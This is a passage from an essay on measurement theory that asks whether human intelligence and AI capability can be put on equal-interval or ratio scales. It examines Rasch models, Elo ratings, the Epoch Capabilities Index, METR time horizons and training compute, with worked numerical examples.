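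This is a plausible age for intelligence to begin, and Martin calls the result a fine confirmation of the method for Thurstone. But the line extends to an age at which nobody can answer a test question. The result also depends on the assumption that a group with no variation has no intelligence, and a thousand identical copies of a capable program would be a counterexample. It depends too on ability following a normal curve at each age. If ability had a long upper tail instead, the same percentages of right answers could fit a scale with different spacing and a different zero. Bayley (1949) still described a single test in absolute units, usable from birth to maturity, as an ideal.

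### When odds equal ability divided by difficulty

Thorndike and Thurstone both had to assume a shape for the distribution of ability in a group. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in 1960 that avoids this by describing what happens when one person meets one question:

odds of a right answer = ability / difficulty

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The table shows the model's predictions for four people and two questions.

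| Person's ability | Question of difficulty 1 | Question of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| 2 | 2 to 1 (67%) | 1 to 2 (33%) |
| 4 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| 8 | 8 to 1 (89%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |

This measure of ability has the properties of a ratio scale. Doubling a person's ability doubles their odds of answering each question correctly, and someone with zero ability would have no chance on any of them. Multiplying all the abilities and difficulties by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged, so any unit can be used.

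Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log-odds = log(ability) − log(difficulty)

Each doubling of ability adds the same amount to its logarithm, about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The zero is arbitrary because it corresponds to an ability of 1, and the choice of unit determines who has that ability. The logarithm of ability is therefore on an interval scale.

Now suppose that two pupils take a maths test with ten equally hard questions, and that one gets 6 right and the other 4. Taking these scores as their true success rates, their odds are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, and the ratio of their abilities is

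(3/2) / (2/3) = 9/4

The first pupil has 2.25 times the ability of the second, although the ratio of their scores is only 1.5. For questions twice as difficult, the model predicts success rates of 43% and 25%. The ratio of the scores would rise to 1.7, but the ratio of the odds would still be 2.25. This is an advance on counting right answers because the comparison does not depend on how hard the test is.

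The scale depends on a decision to make ability proportional to odds. If we took the square root of every ability and difficulty, the data would fit just as well, but doubling ability would mean four times the odds, and the ratio of the two pupils' abilities would be 1.5. As with the bits of C-test ONE, we cannot use a true zero and a good fit to choose between a scale and its square root.

Odds also measure ability poorly at the extremes. A pupil who answers every item correctly has infinite odds of success, and so infinite ability. On a multiple-choice test with five options per item, guessing gives odds of 1 to 4, so even a pupil who knows nothing appears to have some ability.

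In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis uses the 9 to 4 example to raise a more basic objection. Even if the questions represented school maths well, the ratio would compare the pupils' odds of answering them, and nobody would conclude that one pupil was 2.25 times as good at maths. Similarly, a program that beats another on 99.9% of coding problems has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it a thousand times as good at programming.

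### Chess ratings

In a contest, the opponent takes the place of the question. In the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, and a player with a strength of zero always loses.

Chess uses a logarithmic version of the same model, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed. Leaving out draws, the chance that A beats B is

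1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the players' ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, whether the ratings are 1,100 and 1,000 or 2,900 and 2,800. A player rated 2,800 is not twice as strong as one rated 1,400. The gap of 1,400 points corresponds to a strength ratio of 10^3.5, or about 3,200. To double in strength, a player has to gain about 120 points.

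Game results can disprove the model's predictions. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C 76% of the time. The model fails for games like rock-paper-scissors, where A can beat B most of the time and B can beat C most of the time, while C beats A most of the time.

Winning is a fairly direct measure of chess ability, since being good at chess mostly means beating people. Lewis compares this to sprinting, in which someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. But the best chess programs never lose to people, so by that measure they would be infinitely better than people. Much of their advantage comes from avoiding clear mistakes, and it seems odd for that to count for almost everything. When strong programs play each other from the normal starting position, they nearly always draw. Tournament organisers therefore start the games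 from positions that favour one side, which may test a slightly different skill.

Most uses of intelligence, such as diagnosing a patient or designing a bridge, don't involve an opponent. If one doctor or engineer does the task better than a colleague, the comparison shows who is better but not by how much.

### Questions that separate people more sharply

The Rasch model assumes that every question separates people of different ability equally well. Real questions differ in this respect, which test makers call discrimination. The usual remedy is to add an exponent a for each question:

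odds of a right answer = (ability / difficulty)^a

On a question with a = 1, doubling ability still doubles the odds. With a = 2 it multiplies them by 4, and with a = 1/2 by only about 1.4, so having twice the ability no longer has the same effect on the odds for every question. Which of two questions is harder can also depend on the person's ability. Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 1, but the first has an exponent of 1 and the second an exponent of 2. A person with an ability of 2 has odds of 2 to 1 on the first and 4 to 1 on the second, so the second is easier. For a person with an ability of 1/2, the odds are 1 to 2 and 1 to 4, so the second is harder.

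Contests have the same problem. In an example from Lewis, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and they apply for the same jobs. Employers who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while employers who can only detect differences of 50% will choose Bob almost as often as Alice. The same advantage in productivity can therefore give Alice huge odds of winning a job or odds close to even.

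A test maker could keep only questions with equal discrimination. Conjoint measurement theory gives conditions under which the results from those questions would support an interval scale. But if the test maker selects questions because they fit the Rasch model, the finished test's good fit is not evidence for the model. And the scale would still measure the log-odds of answering that kind of question correctly.

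The spacing of the scale also depends on the assumed response curve, which relates the chance of success to the gap between ability and difficulty. Rasch's model sets the log-odds of success equal to that gap, which gives the S-shaped logistic curve. The next table shows how other curves would change the size of three improvements, with the rise from 27% to 50% counted as one unit on every curve.

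| Assumed curve | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | From 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Normal | 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Straight line | 1 | 1.7 | 0.04 |

The three curves nearly agree in the middle of the range. They differ near 100%, where the same improvement measures larger than the first step if we use the logistic curve, but almost nothing if we use the straight line.

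Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess ratings moved from a normal to a logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Detecting this took many games between unequal players, and most tests have too few results where the chance of success is near 0% or 100% to distinguish the two curves.

Mokken scaling, a method with weaker assumptions, requires only that the chance of success on every question rises with ability. Because the rise can follow any curve on each question, stretching or squeezing the ability scale never contradicts the data, so the scale is only ordinal.

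Joel Michell, a psychologist who doubts that mental traits are quantities, has pointed out that we can get intervals from odds only if the questions are imprecise. If everyone above a certain ability always got a question right and everyone below it always got it wrong, every chance would be 0 or 1. With enough such questions we could rank people perfectly, but we could not tell how far apart they were. It seems suspicious that equal units should depend on people sometimes getting answers wrong by chance. Lewis suggests one could reply that a 70% chance of a right answer carries more information than a plain pass. This reply works if the variation comes from the ability itself, but not if it comes from distractions or badly worded questions.

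### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied a model of this kind to AI systems in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The best models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, so a single benchmark can't follow progress for long. Their method combines many benchmarks into one scale, and can compare models that took different ones. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the formula

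score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α_b is the benchmark's discrimination.
- σ is the logistic curve, which turns log-odds into a score between 0 and 1.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fitting procedure estimates all three sets of numbers together from the published scores. The data do not determine the unit or the zero, so both are conventions, as with g. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale.

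The ratio of two ECI scores is not meaningful. In the Rasch model, exponentiating the scores would give a ratio scale. This does not work for ECI because the benchmarks differ in discrimination, so an extra 10 points multiplies the odds of success by a different factor on each benchmark.

Epoch AI agrees in its *FAQ* that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves, but claims that the scale has equal intervals. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities need not rise linearly with the index.

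Lewis argues that these intervals come from the logistic curve, just as the intervals of IQ come from the normal curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that had a floor and a ceiling, and the two versions fitted the benchmark scores about equally well, explaining 86.8% and 86.4% of the variation. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall trend, since a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its rank. But ranks are a poor measure of progress. If a company released 100 small upgrades instead of one large one, its last model would climb 100 places instead of one, though it would be no more capable.

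The more serious problem is that changes in benchmarks can hide a slowdown in AI progress. If each new benchmark separated models more finely than the last, small improvements would produce large rises in scores, which could look like steady progress. The formula can correct for this only under the assumption that all benchmarks have response curves of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. If the shapes can differ, only the order of the models is certain.

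Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. Many of the newer benchmarks tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the reasoning models that appeared around the same time. This might explain why the ECI began to rise faster in 2024. It could also have affected METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work and began to grow faster at about the same time. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the figures would look much the same if the benchmarks had changed and the formula had correctly allowed for it.

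Judgments of how impressive models are do not clearly support equal intervals either. Ho and colleagues estimate that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people were less impressed by it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the many models released in between made the second jump less striking, or that sparse data made the estimates for the older models unreliable. Both are possible, but Lewis gives a simpler explanation, that the statistical model's intervals need not match how impressive an advance is.

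Ho and colleagues also report that their estimates of capability rose in a straight line over time, although their formula contains no dates. This trend makes the index useful for forecasting. The trend would be evidence of equal units only if we already knew that capability had risen at a steady rate.

### Bits of a test

In 2024 the statistician Joakim Wallmark and colleagues proposed a way to convert the results of any item response model into bits, and called the resulting scale a ratio scale. It is based on the entropy of a person's answer to each question, which rises from 0 when failure is certain to 1 bit at a 50% chance of success, then falls back to 0 when success is certain. The scale starts at the lowest ability and adds up the changes in entropy as ability increases, counting both rises and falls as positive. A question therefore contributes 2 bits if the chance of success goes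 from 0 to 100%.

The bits depend only on the chances of success, so stretching or squeezing the original ability scale does not change them. A test maker can therefore measure distances between people without first deciding how ability is spaced.

The distances depend instead on which questions the test includes. Suppose a test has 10 easy questions and 10 hard ones. Emma can answer all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, which gives her 20 bits. Frank can answer all 20 questions, which gives him 40 bits. If the test maker adds 20 more hard questions, Emma still has 20 bits but Frank now has 80, so he goes from twice her score to four times, although neither has changed. A bit on this scale is a constant amount of change in the answers to one test, and calling it a constant amount of intelligence would require a reason to include exactly those questions.

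### Shares of the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use all living people as their reference. They define a task's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can do is at level 1, and one that a thousandth can do is at level 3. An AI system that copes with tasks up to level 3 would then match about one person in a thousand.

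The proposal recalibrates the 18 scales that *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* used for different mental demands. Those scales were meant to have a base of 10, so that each level would cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of 10. Romero and colleagues compared the scales with people's results on school tests and reasoning tests, and found that the bases differed widely. The base was about 32 for the volume of material in a task and about 5 for knowledge. For comprehension it was about 1, so higher levels made almost no difference. For tasks about understanding other people, success rose with the level, probably because there were too few hard questions.

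Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate the world's success rate on each question from the results and background of the people who had taken it. They checked the method by having the models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when using the subgroup's own results as the estimate. On TIMSS, an international test of maths and science, the error was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own results. The models' adjustments therefore seem to have improved the estimates on ICAR but worsened them on TIMSS. Neither check tests the much larger extrapolation from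 a sample to the whole world.

The levels that Romero and colleagues call a ratio scale measure how rare an ability is, not how much of it a person has. The formula does have a true zero, and changing the base only multiplies every level by a constant, but p is still a rank in a population, as it is for IQ, and taking its logarithm does not change that. In the earlier example of men's heights, a tenth of the men are taller than 184 centimetres (level 1), a hundredth are taller than 191.3 (level 2) and a thousandth are taller than 196.6 (level 3). The step from level 1 to level 2 is 7.3 centimetres and the next is 5.3, and a man at level 2 is not twice as tall as one at level 1.

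The share of people who succeed also differs from a person's odds of success. If a tenth of people succeed at a task, the level is the same whether each person succeeds one time in ten or a tenth of people always succeed and the rest never do.

Romero and colleagues compare their approach to horsepower, which James Watt used to describe machines in terms of a familiar animal and which now applies to mills and light bulbs alike. They also point out that the average human foot could serve as a unit for measuring other objects. Both comparisons support using people as a reference point. But power and length already had equal steps before anyone chose a horse or a foot as the unit, whereas the population scale takes both its unit and its spacing from how many people succeed.

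This also makes the levels change when people's abilities do. If better schooling raised the share of adults who can solve a certain equation from 10% to 40%, the equation's level would fall from 1 to 0.4. Fixing the reference population at a certain date would prevent this, just as a horsepower no longer depends on the strength of living horses. It would not help with tasks that nobody can do, which have no finite level. The highest finite level, for a task that only one of the roughly 8 billion people alive can do, is 9.9.

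## Human working time and computation as units

We can time a person doing a task instead of counting how many people can do it. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. Another proposal is to rate AI models by computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Hours and operations each have a true zero and a constant unit, but equal amounts of either may not represent equal amounts of intelligence.

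### How METR's time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures human working time, not how long the AI system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

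METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. It then has the AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

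Here a is higher for more capable systems, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero at a 50% chance of success, so the logarithm of the horizon is a/b. If b is 0.7 and the horizon is 4 hours, the curve predicts 80% success on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon had been about an hour.

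Individual estimates can be very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The ratio between two systems can also depend on the success rate the examiner picks. At 50% success, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, about 2.5 times as long. At 80% success, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about 1.4 times as long as Opus 4.5's. Lewis reports in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it failed actually lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses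 50% at a shorter task length.

### When one version outweighs all earlier progress

Lewis's main objection is that equal increases in human working time do not represent equal increases in ability. If they did, Opus 4.5 would be 293 minutes above zero and Opus 4.6 would have added another 426, making a single version update a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

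Measurement error could explain part of that jump, but the problem would remain because a quantity that keeps doubling gains as much in each doubling as in its entire previous history. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is also about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when horizons are measured in hours.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth comes from how people do tasks, not from AI. In this account, the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability:

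time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

Suppose Grace has an ability of 1 and Henry has an ability of 2. A task of difficulty 2 takes Grace 10 minutes, one of difficulty 3 takes her 100 minutes, and one of difficulty 4 takes her 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Henry needs a tenth of her time for each. Equal steps in difficulty multiply the time by the same factor, so we should measure AI progress by the logarithm of the horizon, counting doublings instead of hours.

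The table compares the two ways of counting, using a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

| Step | Minutes added | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 426 | 1.3 |

Measured in doublings of the horizon, the version update is about a fifth as large as the step from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which is much easier to believe. But the logarithm of a horizon has no true zero, so using it gives up the ratio scale and leaves an interval scale at best.

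### What people's working times show

Psychologists have found that the times people take on tasks, from reaction-time experiments to untimed online tests, roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve. If the median time is 60 minutes, about as many people need more than 120 minutes as need less than 30. A common statistical model treats the logarithm of a person's time as the task's difficulty minus the person's ability, plus random variation. METR's data look similar, with people's times for the same task varying by multiples.

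This is good evidence that ability and difficulty multiply or divide working time. It doesn't show that the logarithm has equal steps of ability, because we can write the same model without logarithms:

time = D / A

D is 10 to the power of the difficulty, and A is 10 to the power of the ability. Grace has an A of 10 and Henry has an A of 100, so Henry is ten times as able on this scale. As with Rasch's model, both versions fit the data equally well.

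Lewis accepts that the numbers can be used with or without logarithms, and that our impressions of ability may be logarithmic, as our impressions of brightness and loudness roughly are. The argument for logarithms therefore depends on judgments about particular cases. A mathematics PhD student may solve a problem thousands of times as fast as a child could, but few people would call the student thousands of times as good at mathematics. That judgment seems sound, but it is too vague to determine the size of a unit.

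Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps for AI systems either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. The relationship was roughly linear except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

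Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability with a model like Rasch's. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, so on these tasks each doubling of the horizon adds a nearly constant amount to the log-odds of success. That amount depends on the assumed logistic curve, and they see no reason to expect the same pattern for tasks longer than the current ones.

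The hours also depend on whom METR times. If everyone it hired had worked twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long and the ratios between horizons would stay the same, as with a change of unit. But how much faster one person is than another varies by task. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code, probably because they knew the code.

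### Hours as a unit of usefulness

Employers often pay for work by the hour, so hours might measure how useful a system is even if they don't measure how intelligent it is. A system that can do a two-hour job seems able to replace twice as much paid work as one that can only do a one-hour job.

However, time horizons do not add up the way paid hours do. Eight one-hour jobs pay as much as one eight-hour job, but METR would count them as a one-hour task done eight times. A system that is reliable only on jobs of up to an hour can still earn a full day's pay. A longer horizon lets it do more kinds of job, and the value of this depends on how much work cannot be split into shorter jobs.

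Software developers' productivity has not grown as fast as horizons. Lewis notes that horizons grew from about 1 hour to about 5 hours during 2025 and 2026. In METR's studies over that period, AI went from slowing developers by about 20% to speeding them up by about 20%, though these results come with many caveats.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for AI agents on the company's own research tasks. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably a few hours at most, far below 27 hours.

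In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such company data with METR's trend. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. A constant factor would be harmless, like the one between metres and miles, but a growing one means that the two sets of tasks also give different rates of AI improvement.

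Some work has no automatic scoring method. When METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon for such work would depend on who judges whether it succeeded.

A more direct measure of usefulness is the time a system saves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, each with a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The 3.6 hours saved are on a ratio scale, where zero means the newer model saves no time. They measure how useful one model is compared with the other on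 this one task.

### Money as a substitute

Hours of work, electricity and computation all have prices, so their costs can be added to give one figure. To use Goertzel's efficiency formula, somebody had to decide how many joules count the same as one second, and market prices supply such an exchange rate.

METR used prices in this way to define an expenditure horizon, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. An AI system is often cheaper than a person for small improvements and more expensive for large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours to cut training time by 1%, which cost roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

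Dollars meet Stevens's criteria for a ratio scale, but an expenditure horizon can change even when the AI system does not. If wages doubled and computing costs stayed the same, the system would be cheaper than human workers at larger budgets than before.

Lewis considers economic indicators perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress, because they measure something people care about. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, but not how much more capable it is. If a rival gave away an equally good model, that price could quickly fall to zero.

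### Computation as a local currency

In 2023 a computer scientist proposed measuring the intelligence of language models by the computation used to train them, as we measure wealth in dollars. Dollars work well within one country and period, but comparisons between countries or centuries have to allow for different prices. He called computation a similarly "local" unit, which applies to models with the same general design, trained according to the best current practice. He suggested the neuron as the local unit for species in the human genus.

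He did not want a universal scale that could rank people, elephants and GPT-4, because he doubted that their intelligence could be compared on a single dimension. For example, people seem more intelligent than elephants in most respects, but elephants have impressive memories.

The number of operations used to train a model has a true zero, an untrained model, and every operation counts the same. But it measures what went into the model, as years of schooling measure what went into an education. The proposal is that more computation makes a model more intelligent, not that twice the computation makes it twice as intelligent, so it only ranks models by intelligence.

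Operations at different stages of training can also have very different effects. In 2023 more than 99.9% of a model's training computation went into learning to predict text, and the rest into making it a better assistant. Yet small models with good assistant training could compete in users' ratings with models that had used about 100 times as much computation. Under the proposal, this last stage adds usefulness but not intelligence. Computation can then still serve as the unit, but only by excluding much of the improvement people notice in models.

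Better training methods produce more ability from the same amount of computation. Researchers correct for this with effective computation, the amount that an older reference method would need to match a model's performance. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation that the reference method does, each of its operations counts as ten. Lewis points out that this gives a ratio scale of efficiency, but that ten times the effective computation need not make a model ten times as capable.

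In the invented example below, each doubling of computation multiplies the time horizon by 1.5, and a new method needs half as much computation as the old one.

| Model | Method | Computation | Effective computation | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 1 unit | 1 unit | 1 hour |
| B | Old | 2 units | 2 units | 1.5 hours |
| C | Old | 4 units | 4 units | 2.25 hours |
| D | New | 2 units | 4 units | 2.25 hours |

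B used twice as much computation as A, but its tasks are only 1.5 times as long. Doubling A's horizon with the old method would take about 3.3 times the computation. D used the same amount of computation as B but can do longer tasks. Effective computation correctly puts D level with C, but C is still 4 times A when measured in computation and 2.25 times A when measured in hours.

The correction also assumes that the new method saves the same share of computation for every model. If it halved the computation needed for small models but cut it by 90% for large ones, the conversion rate would vary with model size.

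### A person, an animal and a committee

The professionals whom METR timed had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, according to Lewis. If horizons measured ability on a ratio scale, Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, would be eight times as good an engineer as they are, a conclusion Lewis rejects. The professionals' short horizon may partly reflect patience, since someone who gives up on a long task has failed it but might have finished it with another week. Computation is even harder to use as a unit for a person, because we would have to decide whether to count only the brain's activity over one lifetime or also the evolution that shaped the brain.

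On METR's software tasks, a dog and an earthworm would both have a time horizon of zero. We could design tasks for animals instead, but some would have no human completion time. For example, a bat can catch a moth in complete darkness by listening for echoes, which no unaided person could do however long they tried. Counting neurons or measuring brains avoids the need for tasks, but ranking by brain size would put elephants above people.

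A committee's score depends on which quantity we count. Suppose that 100 copies of an AI model, each with a one-hour horizon, work side by side on separate problems. They can finish 100 one-hour problems in the time one copy takes to finish one, but their horizon is still an hour. Copying the model requires no extra training, so the training computation is the same as for one copy. Running the copies takes 100 times as much computation, and an employer who paid by the task would pay 100 times as much. If the copies worked together, they might complete a task that none could manage alone, and only then would their horizon be longer.

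## Whether one more unit can mean the same at every level

Every second, hour or bit is the same size, but gaining one more may not add the same amount of intelligence at every level. The LessWrong commenter who proposed measuring intelligence with bits and seconds wanted a scale on which "+1" means the same thing wherever a person starts. Another commenter did not find this requirement obvious and asked for a reason. Whether there is a good reason depends on what has to stay the same from one level to the next.

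### Same rule, same amount or same benefit

The easiest condition to meet is that every unit follows the same rule. All eight kinds of measure meet it, as the middle column of the table shows.

| Measure | What every extra unit does | Why the gain in intelligence may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility above a baseline | Adds the same utility | Good and brilliant engineers may earn the same reward |
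| Bits of optimization | Halves the target | Intelligent agents do not search blindly |
| Universal intelligence | Adds the same expected reward | Rewards have a ceiling |
| Compression | Saves one more bit per character | The last savings may take the most understanding |
| Difficulty of patterns solved | Doubles a blind search | Solvers do not try every rule in turn |
| Processing speed | Adds one bit per second | A quick answer may be a poor one |
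| Log-odds of success | Multiplies the odds by the same factor | The spacing depends on an assumed curve |
| Time horizon | Adds one hour of skilled work | One version update can add more hours than all earlier progress |

IQ also meets this condition, since every point is a fifteenth of a standard deviation. But the commenter seems to have wanted each unit to represent the same amount of intelligence. For each measure, the right-hand column gives a reason to doubt that its units do. None of these reasons proves that the units are unequal, because proof would require another scale whose units we already knew to be equal.

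Units can be equal without each bringing the same practical benefit. One more kilogram in a suitcase costs nothing if the suitcase is well under the airline's limit, but may cost a large fee if it is exactly at the limit. Heating a kilogram of water from 20 to 21 degrees Celsius takes about 4 kilojoules. Heating a kilogram of ice from half a degree below freezing to half a degree above takes about 80 times as much, because the ice has to melt. Both are increases of one kelvin, despite the difference in energy. Similarly, a unit of intelligence could be the same size at every level even if one more unit got a struggling student through an exam and did nothing for a student who already got full marks.

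### Claims that need equal steps

The sceptical commenter had a point, because many uses of a measure do not need equal steps. A ranking is enough to choose the better of two systems. METR's trend could also correctly predict which tasks AI systems will complete next year, even if an extra hour of human work does not represent the same increase in intelligence at every level.

To say that AI progress is speeding up or has hit a wall, we have to compare this year's gain with last year's. When the two gains lie at different points on the scale, the comparison is valid only if a unit means the same at both.

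Claims about diminishing returns make the same assumption. Suppose that people with IQs of 100, 115 and 130 earn an average of 40,000, 50,000 and 55,000 dollars a year. The second 15 points raise income by half as much as the first 15. One explanation is that extra intelligence becomes less valuable. Another, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises for relationships of this kind, is that each IQ point represents less intelligence near the top. In that case, an equal increase in intelligence could be worth the same amount at every level. The incomes fit both explanations equally well.

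Saying that one person is "ten times smarter" than another requires a scale with a true zero as well as equal steps. A "10x engineer" usually means someone who produces ten times as much as a typical colleague. That is a claim about output, which an employer could check by adding up the value of the work, without a scale of intelligence.

### Why doublings can always become equal steps

Suppose that each year we measure how many random tries blind search needs to match an AI system's answer.

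| Year | Random tries needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 11 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 12 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 13 |

In tries, the system gained 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096, so its progress accelerated. In bits, it gained 1 every year, so its progress was steady. The bits are the logarithms of the tries, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log₂(2x) = log₂(x) + 1

"Twice the search" and "one more bit" therefore describe the same result. More results of this kind could not show which description measures intelligence in equal steps, because we can convert every result from one to the other.

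The choice of scale can greatly change how large one gap in ability is relative to another. For example, a chess beginner might be rated 800, a club player 1,600 and a champion 2,800. In rating points, the gap between the club player and the champion is 1.5 times the gap between the beginner and the club player. If we instead use the same games to calculate strengths proportional to the odds of winning, the players score 1, 100 and 100,000, and the upper gap is about 1,000 times the lower one.

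Disagreements about AI progress can arise in the same way. Lewis argues that the nearly straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the steep curve of METR's time horizons show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

### Joining rods and joining minds

The same choice exists for length, which we could record in doublings, so that rods of 1, 2 and 4 metres had lengths of 0, 1 and 2. Physicists prefer metres because laying rods end to end then corresponds to adding their lengths. A 1-metre rod and a 2-metre rod make 3 metres. In doublings, the same two rods have lengths of 0 and 1, but together they make about 1.58. Measurement theorists call this kind of joining concatenation. If we insist that it must correspond to adding, we can use only metres and their multiples, such as feet, which gives a ratio scale.

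Which quantity adds depends on how we join things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of electrical resistors. If we connect two 2-ohm resistors in series, one after another, their resistances add to make 4 ohms. If we connect them side by side, they make 1 ohm, because their conductances add (conductance is 1 divided by resistance). The steps from 1 ohm to 2 and from 2 to 3 are equal in resistance, but in conductance the first is three times as large as the second.

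Minds can also be joined in several ways. If two people work on separate problems, their output per hour adds. But this scale measures productivity, and a large enough crowd of children would score higher on it than any mathematician.

Two people can also work on the same problem separately and succeed if either of them solves it. If their failures are independent, their chances of failure multiply, so the logarithms of those chances add. This gives a scale in bits:

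score = log₂(1 / chance of failure)

Someone who never solves the problem scores 0, and each extra bit halves the chance of failure. Suppose Ida fails 50% of the time and Jon fails 25% of the time. Ida scores 1 bit and Jon scores 2. Two people like Ida, working independently, would both fail 25% of the time, so Jon is as likely to solve the problem as at least one of them is.

On a harder puzzle, Ida fails 90% of the time and Jon fails 60% of the time. Five Idas would all fail about 59% of the time, so Jon is now equivalent to nearly five Idas. On a puzzle that Jon sometimes solves and Ida never can, no number of Idas would match him. The ratio therefore differs from puzzle to puzzle. If Jon were equivalent to two Idas on every puzzle, this would be an excellent ratio scale of problem-solving ability.

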